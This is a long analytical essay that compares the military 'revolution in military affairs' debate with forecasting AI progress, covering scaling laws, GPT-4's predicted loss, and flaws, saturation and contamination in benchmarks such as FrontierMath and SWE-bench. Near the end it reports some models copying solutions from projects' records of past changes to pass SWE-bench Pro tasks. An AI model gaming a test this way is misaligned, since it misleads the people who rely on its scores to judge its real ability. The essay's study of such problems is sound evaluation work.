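It is harder to tell how far the result extends. RAND's analysts chose air combat because it was relatively simple and had good data, and they recommended studies of more complex missions. RAND (2006) used computer simulations of combat to estimate the effect of networking on Army ground forces. The enemy in the F-15 trials also had only voice radio. A real enemy could buy its own data link, and British experience suggests that this could change the outcome. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the best Royal Air Force pilots had never done better than a draw against American F-15Cs. After they received Link 16 and developed new tactics, one squadron beat F-15Cs that had only voice radio by about four to one.

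The strategist Colin Gray warned in 1996 that rivals would copy the new systems quickly because commercial companies had developed most of the technology, and that whatever worked in one war might fail in the next precisely because it had worked. Lin calls the belief that a new weapon will give a permanent advantage the "fallacy of the last move." The F-15 trials measured an advantage at one moment, against an enemy who did not respond.

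### O'Hanlon's ratings

In a book published in 2000, Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, tried to test the RMA as a whole by forecasting how much 29 kinds of military technology would advance by 2020. He relied on basic physics, the engineering literature and conversations with experts, including some at the weapons laboratories. He rated an advance "moderate" if it would improve performance by a few percent or at most a couple of tens of percent, "high" if by perhaps 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" if it would let armed forces attempt important tasks they previously could not. If the thesis was right, many of the 29 should have been heading for revolutionary change. He expected it only in computer hardware and computer software.

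In 2018 he graded himself.

| Rating in 2000 | Number of technologies | O'Hanlon's judgment in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 moderate; 2 high (radar and radio sensors, missiles) |
| High | 8 | 7 moderate; 1 revolutionary (robotics) |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 revolutionary |

O'Hanlon concludes that his caution was generally right, and it was right on the main point. Armies did not replace tanks with fast, lightly armored vehicles, and nothing in the trends for engines or armor had suggested that they could. Contrary to some proponents' forecasts, the oceans did not become transparent, because light and radio waves barely penetrate seawater and sonar was already a mature technology. In 2006 a Chinese submarine went undetected until it surfaced within about five miles of an American aircraft carrier.

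The table is less impressive as a forecasting record, though. Nineteen of its 29 ratings matched the 2018 judgments, and every "high" rating turned out to be too high or too low. Rating all 29 technologies as moderate would have produced 24 matches, but it would have missed computers, the most important case.

The ratings also depend on what one counts. Infrared detectors became up to 100 times more sensitive over twenty years, as measured by the number of pixels in an array. O'Hanlon still kept his rating for optical and infrared sensors at moderate, because infrared light cannot pass through water, soil or metal, so what soldiers can detect has changed much less than the detectors. That is a sensible judgment, but someone who counted the hundredfold gain could call the same technology revolutionary, and O'Hanlon accepts that the point is debatable. He calls the three categories subjective,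 and he was judging his own forecasts.

He admits two misses. He underestimated robotics because small, cheap processors, better sensors and other advances combined in ways he could not see by looking at each technology separately, and because the wars after 2001 gave the armed forces urgent reasons to use armed drones. He also did not foresee how vulnerable forces would become by depending on computers, which he thinks may be the most consequential development of the period. He correctly forecast the progress of computers but missed much of its effect on warfare.

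### Transformation as a whole

By the early 2000s the Pentagon had adopted the RMA as policy under the name "transformation," and in 2003 it planned to spend about $263 billion on it over six years. The official aim was a force in which all the services shared one network and had "rapid decision superiority." In December 2004 GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, asked how anyone would know whether the spending was producing results.

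The auditors could not find a way to check the Pentagon's progress toward transformation. According to GAO's *Military Transformation* (2004), the Pentagon had set six long-term goals in 2001 and added others in later documents, but had not revised them to fit the new concepts of operation that were supposed to be the foundation of the effort. Without settled goals, it had no performance measures for them. Part of the difficulty was that officials were still writing the concepts while the services planned what to buy. The Pentagon answered that the services' annual plans and the yearly review of them were enough. GAO replied that the Pentagon's annual report contained no measures of results.

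GAO eventually closed all three of its recommendations because the Pentagon had taken no action on them. By then, the Pentagon had disbanded the Office of Force Transformation. Concern about the strategy extended beyond GAO. The Heritage Foundation's *A Congressional Guide to Defense Transformation* complained that after four years the strategy's full character was "still far from clear."

Without measures, Congress could not learn from the program whether the thesis was true. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), supporters also argued that transformation would cost less in the long run than continuing to modernize existing forces. Testing that claim would require a reliable price for the force that the Pentagon chose not to build. The cost of failure was easier to see, and Plummer puts the cost of canceling Future Combat Systems, one of the programs in the transformation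 plans, at tens of billions of dollars.

The Pentagon did try to test the ideas together. In the summer of 2002, Joint Forces Command, which was responsible for testing new concepts, held Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game costing about $250 million that combined computer simulation with live troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats and sank sixteen American ships in the simulation.

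Officials restored the ships and continued. Van Riper objected that they then restricted what his side could do. He gave up command and complained publicly that they had scripted the game to validate the new concepts. The Pentagon replied that live troops were available only for a limited time, and ending a two-week experiment in its first days would have wasted them. That is a fair reason for restarting the game but a much weaker one for limiting the enemy afterward, because a thinking enemy was the part of the test that trials of individual weapons could not supply. The sinking was one attack in one simulation, so it shows little about how a real fleet would have fared. But because of the restrictions, the eventual American victory was not evidence for the concepts either.

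### Technology or skill

The strongest evidence for the RMA was the 1991 Gulf War victory. Coalition losses were extraordinarily low, at fewer than one death for every 3,000 soldiers, and proponents credited the new weapons. In a 1996 article, the American defense analyst Stephen Biddle pointed out that units with older equipment had also suffered very few losses, and that Iraqi troops had made basic mistakes, such as digging their tanks in badly and failing to post guards to warn of an attack.

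Biddle used a computer simulation of one tank battle to separate the causes. American losses rose when the Americans had no thermal sights, which let them see through darkness and blowing sand. Losses also rose sharply when the Americans kept the sights but the Iraqis had prepared their positions properly. He concluded that advanced weapons had magnified the difference in skill between the two armies, so the same weapons would achieve much less against an enemy who made fewer mistakes.

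The war in Afghanistan, which began in 2001, was a second test. Early on, American aircraft destroyed Taliban troops who stood in the open, but al-Qaeda fighters learned to disperse and hide. During Operation Anaconda in March 2002, American forces watched a small valley intensively from the air and still found fewer than half of the enemy's positions before soldiers walked into them. Biddle took this to mean that force employment, his term for the tactics and doctrine with which an army uses its weapons, still mattered as much as the weapons.

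His argument is hard to prove, because he could rerun the 1991 Gulf War only in a simulation and the Afghan evidence comes from a handful of battles. But it challenges the RMA more seriously than any dispute over hit rates does. He accepted that the weapons worked and the victories were real, but disagreed about how much of the outcome the weapons explained. The published numbers could not settle that, since a good army with good weapons would beat a bad army under either theory.

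### What the quick victories proved

The thesis was partly right. Lin credits precision strikes, stealth and networked command with the 100-hour ground victory in 1991 and the swift defeat of Iraq's regular forces in 2003. He sees their limits in the insurgency that followed, when the United States had political aims that defeating an army could not achieve. A RAND history of the 2003 war by Perry, Darilek and colleagues, *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, is subtitled "Decisive War, Elusive Peace." Gray had remarked in 1996 that it was odd to concentrate on repeating the Gulf War when many observers expected smaller and more political conflicts.

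Even so, the victories did not settle the matter for the proponents. Krepinevich wrote after "a series of stunning U.S. military operations" that it would be easy to conclude the revolution had arrived, but he called it unfinished. He may have been right. James Wirtz, writing in Military Strategy Magazine, considers the drones used in Ukraine to be the next phase of the same revolution. But the thesis is very difficult to refute if the revolution can be called unfinished after a run of victories, and if a weapon hardly anyone predicted can be counted as its next phase thirty years later.

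For the RMA, then, premise 1 is false of the parts and of single engagements, because outsiders could count guided bombs, compare claimed hit rates with audited ones and read the results of the F-15 trials. Premise 1 is true of the revolution as a whole, but for a different reason than with SDI, which could be fully tested only in a nuclear war. The United States fought wars with the new weapons, and people still disagreed about whether the revolution had happened because they had never agreed on what would count as a revolution.

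AGI may be in the same position, since AI researchers can measure parts and increasingly whole tasks but have no agreed result that would mark its arrival. AI forecasters do have two advantages over RMA proponents. RMA proponents applied the growth rate of computer chips to vehicles and rockets, which had not improved at anything like that rate, while task horizons measure something much closer to the ability being forecast. Aschenbrenner's target is also narrower than "war" and has no enemy trying to defeat it. These advantages help only if forecasters stay close to what they have measured.

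## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

The scaling laws that impressed Buchanan are among the most regular trends in AI, but they track loss, which is far removed from anything a user would notice. Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text it did not train on. An average loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5 percent, and a loss of 2 means about 14 percent.

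### How researchers make a scaling law

Training the largest models many times to find the best settings would cost too much, so researchers experiment on small ones. They train a family of models that differ in size and amount of training text, then record each model's compute and final loss. Compute is easy to estimate, because training takes about six operations per token for every parameter (the numbers that training adjusts). They plot loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples. A power law appears on this chart as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The researchers then extend the line to predict the loss at amounts of compute that nobody has used yet.

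The 2020 paper that Buchanan praised, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), did this at OpenAI with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Its law for compute is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how researchers split it into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 percent. A model with a loss of 3 would come down to 2.67 and would typically give the right token a probability of 7 percent instead of 5. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million.

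The law held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, although Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory of why. Later researchers have mostly found the same slope. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares the published exponents, nearly all of which are close to 0.05 when researchers fit a pure power law.

A pure power law cannot hold forever, because the loss would eventually fall almost to zero, and text is not perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their equations would contradict one another at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Their recipe for using compute efficiently put most of any increase into larger models and added training text too slowly to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used ten to fifty times that many operations three years later, but by then other researchers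 had replaced the recipe.

### The correction of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from training it on too little data. Both shrink as developers increase N and D. E, estimated at 1.69, is the error that remains at any scale, because even a perfect model could not always predict which of several sensible words a writer will choose next.

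The new formula changed the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5 percent, over 7 points higher. The researchers had based one of their three estimates of the best recipe on runs with at most about 1/200 of Chinchilla's compute, so the advice held well beyond the scale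 of those runs.

Much of the disagreement came from how the 2020 experiments were set up. Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for every run, which made shorter training look less effective than it is, and many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) attributes the disagreement to another setting, a warm-up phase too long for small models. When the researchers tuned each size of model separately, their results agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues. The 2020 results followed a straight line, but the advice based on them was still wrong. Several developers had trained their largest models on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

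The 2022 paper also had mistakes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication attempt by Epoch AI, recovered data for 240 of the runs from the position and color of dots in a published chart, and found that the published formula did not fit them. The software used to fit the formula in the 2022 paper had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed, and rounding had made the fit worse. Margins of error as narrow as the paper's would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

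The table compares the two fits. Its figures for Chinchilla's loss and the corrected figure in the last row are calculated from the formulas.

| | Published fit, 2022 | Corrected fit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that scaling cannot remove (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss above E | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Chinchilla's predicted total loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |
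| Compute needed to halve the loss above E | About 90-fold | About 50-fold |

The two formulas give nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla, but the corrected one implies that almost a third less error remained to be removed. Scaling laws therefore predict the next model's loss more reliably than they predict where the trend ends.

Under the corrected formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower its total loss by only about 3 percent, compared with 11 percent under the pure power law, but it would remove a third of the loss above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the loss above the floor is the more meaningful number, since even a small decrease in it might represent a large gain in quality. Whether progress appears to be slowing can therefore depend on which of the two measures is used.

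This history gives some support to premise 2, that outsiders can check AI progress against public numbers. Rival laboratories corrected each other within two years, and a small research group found errors in a leading laboratory's figures using only a chart. The equivalent check of SDI's best-known interceptor test took ten years.

### A forecast made in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, training compute and data, but it contains the strongest case of a scaling law predicting a result in advance. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's researchers predicted its final loss on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data. They fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to smaller models trained by the same methods, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from GPT-4 itself. GPT-4's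 final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from the results of models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered their predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

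Other abilities were harder to foresee. Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse, requires a model to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. OpenAI's published forecasts also did not cover the exams in the same report. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored near the 10th percentile and GPT-4 near the 90th, a jump that could not have been predicted from the loss curve alone.

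The loss forecast is good evidence for premise 3, that the trends are regular enough to predict later results. O'Hanlon's forecasts of military technology used three broad categories, while OpenAI predicted a number, so even a small error would have shown. But OpenAI, like O'Hanlon, judged its own forecast, and a company has less reason to publish a forecast that failed than one that succeeded. Outsiders could not repeat the test because the code was private and the chart gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

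The forecast is also more than three years old, and recent work is more cautious about small experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found estimates of scaling laws hard to reproduce and called those based on small models unreliable. OpenAI had worked hard to make training behave the same way at every size, so the regularity was partly a result of engineering. A developer who changes methods between the small runs and the large one may lose it.

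### From loss to ability

Inferring useful ability from loss is a smaller leap than the RMA proponents' inference from chips to vehicles, because a model that predicts text better usually also answers questions better. Premise 4 still depends on that inference, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep leading to better performance on language tasks. They compared loss to economic growth, a smooth total that doesn't show which technologies produced it.

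Smooth progress in loss can produce sudden progress on a test. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple model in which an answer is correct only if all T of its tokens are right. If L is the loss above the floor, the chance of success is e^(−LT). With a 100-token answer and an L of 0.05, the chance is less than 1 percent. Halving L raises it to 8 percent, a second halving to 29 percent, and a third to 54 percent. Real answers are less strict, since many wordings are acceptable and one mistake makes others more likely. But the model explains why a forecaster who predicted the loss perfectly could still be surprised by a test score without knowing T.

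Studies find only a loose link between a model's loss and its performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. After the usual mathematical transformation, the relation should be a straight line, but it was close to one in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few.

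That paper also suggests that prediction is possible without a simple formula. The researchers trained a neural network on the past scores and token-by-token losses of publicly available models and used it to predict later scores on 66 tasks. Its average error was 2.0 percent, against 3.6 percent for a standard S-shaped curve. A curve of the wrong shape can stay close to the data over a short range, so the S-shaped curve's fairly low error doesn't necessarily contradict Lourie and colleagues' result. The neural network extrapolates partly from past performance on the ability it is predicting, so it needs test scores as well as loss.

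*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which David Owen could use models' compute to predict their combined score on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, but not their scores on the individual tasks.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a method from intelligence testing, which it applies to more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks. The method separates a general ability, which helps on every benchmark, from a specific ability for each one. It also adjusts for who submitted a model and how they had tuned it.

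Hardy and colleagues found that general ability rose strongly and consistently with model size. On their scale, a model with ten times as many parameters gained 1.05 in general ability and 0.52 in the specific ability for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that rewards knowledge. The same increase in size changed the specific abilities for the other five benchmarks, which include hard science questions, mathematics and following instructions, by between −0.08 and 0.13. Gains specific to following instructions came almost entirely from tuning. They conclude that a scaling law is a set of slopes, one for each ability.

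This finding supports Aschenbrenner, because a general ability does increase with size. But that ability is general across six written tests, which fall far short of covering most cognitive work. A skeptic can reasonably ask whether judgment or planning in a real organization would improve with size as the general ability did, or barely change, as other abilities did. The data also come from models that anyone can download, many of them modified versions of the same few originals, and the researchers measured size instead of compute.

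### Measures that flatten and measures that do not

How fast AI seems to improve also depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues divide measures by what happens as compute grows exponentially. Any measure with a maximum, such as a test score out of 100, must flatten, and the gap between the best-funded developer and a poorer one closes in the long run because both approach the same limit. Loss behaves the same way because it has a floor. Measures with no maximum can keep growing, and so can the lead of whoever spends most.

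The same ability can often be measured both by a score that levels off and by one that keeps growing. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1 percent of the steps in a task, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes 82 percent of 20-step tasks. Halving the error rate raises that to 90 percent, and halving it again raises it to 95 percent, so the gains shrink as the score nears 100 percent. The length of task that the model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles with each halving, from 69 steps to 138 and then 277, and has no upper limit.

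Both measures are valid, and which one matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who checks an AI's work every few hours cares about accuracy over those hours and will see less and less difference between models, while someone who wants to hand over ever longer jobs will keep seeing improvement. Chess engines' ratings can keep climbing, but an engine on a cheap phone already beats the world champion. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive work, it is a fixed threshold like beating the champion, and improvement beyond that threshold doesn't affect whether AI has reached it.

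The distinction also affects the 2022 limits on selling chips to China. Fogelson and colleagues argue that such limits can only delay a rival's progress on abilities that flatten, but can sustain a gap on abilities that don't. Their method does not work for contests in which only rank counts, such as a contract that goes to the best bidder. War is much like this, since a small lead may decide a battle even when both sides are close to the limit of what the technology can do. This is another reason for caution about premise 4 in the military case.

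Under the model of task length, compute alone does not explain how quickly AI has progressed. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute under the 2022 formula, or about 50 times under the corrected one. Aschenbrenner's two trends together multiply effective compute by ten each year. At that rate, the task horizon should double roughly every two years, but measured horizons have doubled within months. The model may be too crude, since it assumes every step is independent and equally hard. Another likely reason is that developers now improve models in ways the compute laws of 2020 and 2022 did not cover.

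### Reinforcement learning and inference

Epoch AI says that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came later and did better on most tests. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI does not publish the figures. If it is right, a forecaster who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

The scaling laws described so far cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This stage became much more important with the reasoning models that appeared from 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. It has its own scaling laws, with a different shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that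 a power law fitted the results poorly and that an S-shaped curve was more stable:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C½ / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling R would approach with unlimited compute, C½ is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The pass rate R is closer to a useful ability than loss is, but the researchers measured it on the same kind of problems as those used in training, so the curve does not show how far the skill carries over to other work.

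The location of the ceiling is hard to determine. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) fitted its results with both an S-shaped curve and a line that has no ceiling and is straight on a logarithmic scale. Both fitted well, as one would expect if the data came from the middle of an S, where the curve is nearly straight. As a further check, the paper fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of training and extended them to step 350. That is less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of 10,000 in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. On this evidence, a forecaster can't tell whether ten times more reinforcement learning would bring another large gain or almost none.

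Pretraining loss still matters, perhaps more than the GPT-5 case suggests. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers pretrained models to different levels of loss and then gave them reinforcement learning. Models with lower loss performed better afterward, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99, and the relationship grew stronger with more reinforcement learning compute. Loss was a weaker guide to performance before reinforcement learning. Models that had trained on more text also improved faster. The experiments included models of only 20 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla, so it is uncertain whether the result holds for commercial models. If it does, reinforcement learning makes loss a better measure of ability, but only for someone who also knows how much of it each model received.

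Scaling laws may hold for reinforcement learning more widely. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found power laws for the best model size and settings at a given compute budget. An agent trained using these laws set a record of 54 percent on Craftax, a difficult game benchmark. But the agent learned only to play a game, and few studies of this kind exist, according to the paper.

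Inference compute is what a model uses each time it answers. Developers can spend more of it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. For repeated attempts, Fogelson and colleagues give a law that often fits well:

ln(pass rate) ≈ a × k^b

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants. If a were −1 and b were −0.5, one attempt would solve 37 percent of problems, four attempts 61 percent and a hundred attempts 90 percent. The first few extra attempts help a lot, and later ones help very little. The law assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer, which is easy for a program with automatic tests and much harder for a strategic plan. Fogelson and colleagues add that task horizons have so far shown sharply diminishing returns to inference compute.

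A developer can therefore improve a model by using more compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning or each answer, and can trade one against another. Each has its own fitted law, but Fogelson and colleagues leave a single formula for training and inference to future work. OpenAI's researchers could forecast GPT-4's loss because they had only one quantity to extrapolate. Forecasting a current reasoning model's performance the same way would require all three quantities and a rule for combining their effects.

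## Saturation, contamination and errors in benchmarks

A forecaster who knows a model's loss still has to find out what the model can do, usually by running it on a benchmark. Benchmarks quickly become less useful because the best models come to answer almost every question or have seen the questions during training. Sometimes a reviewer also finds that much of the marking was wrong. In 2026, all of these problems affected tests that AI companies had cited for months as evidence of progress.

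### Saturation

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Each problem has a definite answer, which a model submits as a short program so a computer can mark it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

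When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch corrected errors in the benchmark's problems in June 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the new set, ahead of every other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6 percent for the company's new flagship model.

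Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, so a later model can improve on it by only one problem. A model slightly better than Astra and a model that could settle famous conjectures would both get 41 out of 41.

Epoch AI already had a harder test, FrontierMath Erdős. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős that he thought were both important and difficult, an approach Epoch calls highly subjective. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved two of the problems, or 3 percent, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra therefore scores almost full marks on the easier test and almost nothing on this one, and neither score shows how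 well it does on problems of intermediate difficulty.

The rise on Tier 4 is still evidence of progress, because models cannot guess the answers to problems that take specialists hours. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs by various models on the easier tiers and found that 57 percent of the problems had been solved in at least one run. Eight months later Claude Fable 5 alone solved 87 percent of Tiers 1 to 3, although some of that gain came from the corrections.

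The speed of the improvement on Tier 4 is harder to interpret. If all the problems were about equally hard, a small improvement would take a model from solving almost none of them to solving almost all, whereas scores would rise slowly if the problems varied widely in difficulty. AI crossed the range of difficulty in Tier 4 within fourteen months, but the scores don't show how wide that range was.

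### Broken questions

A large share of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contained errors. Epoch repaired two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the marking program for one of them had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. After a larger, AI-assisted review that spring, Epoch corrected 135 problems and deleted 12, together 42 percent of the original 350.

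The errors affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If a correct solution to a faulty problem earned no credit, a solver who answered every problem correctly would have scored about 62 percent on the original set. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent was therefore closer to the maximum than it appeared, and part of the jump to 88 percent came from fixing the test. After the correction, Epoch AI found that models ranked in a similar order but all scored higher.

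Errors in a coding benchmark made progress appear to stall. SWE-bench takes real problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and its solution is accepted only if it passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI and a group of software engineers removed the faulty problems they could find and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months.

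OpenAI then examined the 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too strict. One required a function named "get_annotation," which the description never mentioned, so correct programs that used any other name failed.
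- In 18.8 percent, the tests covered extra work. One programmer's change had fixed three separate problems, and the description covered only the last of them.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had various other faults.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because models struggled with them. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would therefore score about 84 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 percent. The slowdown in scores was probably due to the limits of the test rather than the limits of AI.

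OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the advice in July 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 of those tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, while human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher, because neither the agents nor the engineers examined tasks the filter had passed.

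By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. With 30 percent of the tasks broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70 percent, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, and a model might also have guessed an unstated requirement. Copying is a worse explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Broken tasks can thus make a score too low or too high, and the score alone doesn't show which.

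### Contamination

SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, because its problems and solutions are all public. OpenAI checked for it by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to fifteen turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original solution, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the wording of the description and the exact line numbers of the fix.

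GPT-5 had the answers when it questioned the models, so its questions could have revealed part of them. OpenAI used another model to check for such leaks and had people review the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples but not how many of the 500 tasks the models had seen, so it is hard to tell how much contamination raised their scores.

Contamination probably helps most where the test is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible because of their flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows it recalled the setting from the software's later release notes. An equally skilled model that had never seen the notes would probably have failed.

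Benchmark developers usually guard against contamination by keeping test problems secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, reports top scores only on tasks it has not published. FrontierMath is only partly secret, because OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should do better on those. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the opposite for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it could not.

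GPT-5.4 Pro showed the same pattern on Tier 4, scoring 25 percent on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55 percent on those Epoch held back. On Tiers 1 to 3 it did slightly better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, scoring 52 percent against 42. Epoch did not treat either difference as statistically significant. Samples this small would reveal widespread memorization but could easily miss a few leaked problems, and the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch held back may be easier.

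Another protection against contamination is to test models on events that happened after their training. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent on it. OpenAI worried that those flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39 percent on that version. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol fell further, from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. Some of the drop may have come from harder problems or different scoring. On the newer version, Astra's ability looks much lower, but its improvement over Sol looks larger.

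### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra on the day it launched, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. Both come from the same unpublished games and the same scoring method, which compares how many actions the model needs with how many people need. They differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls how much it can remember between moves.

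Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer to keep the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and condense a long history into a summary. The table shows Astra's scores at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
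|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

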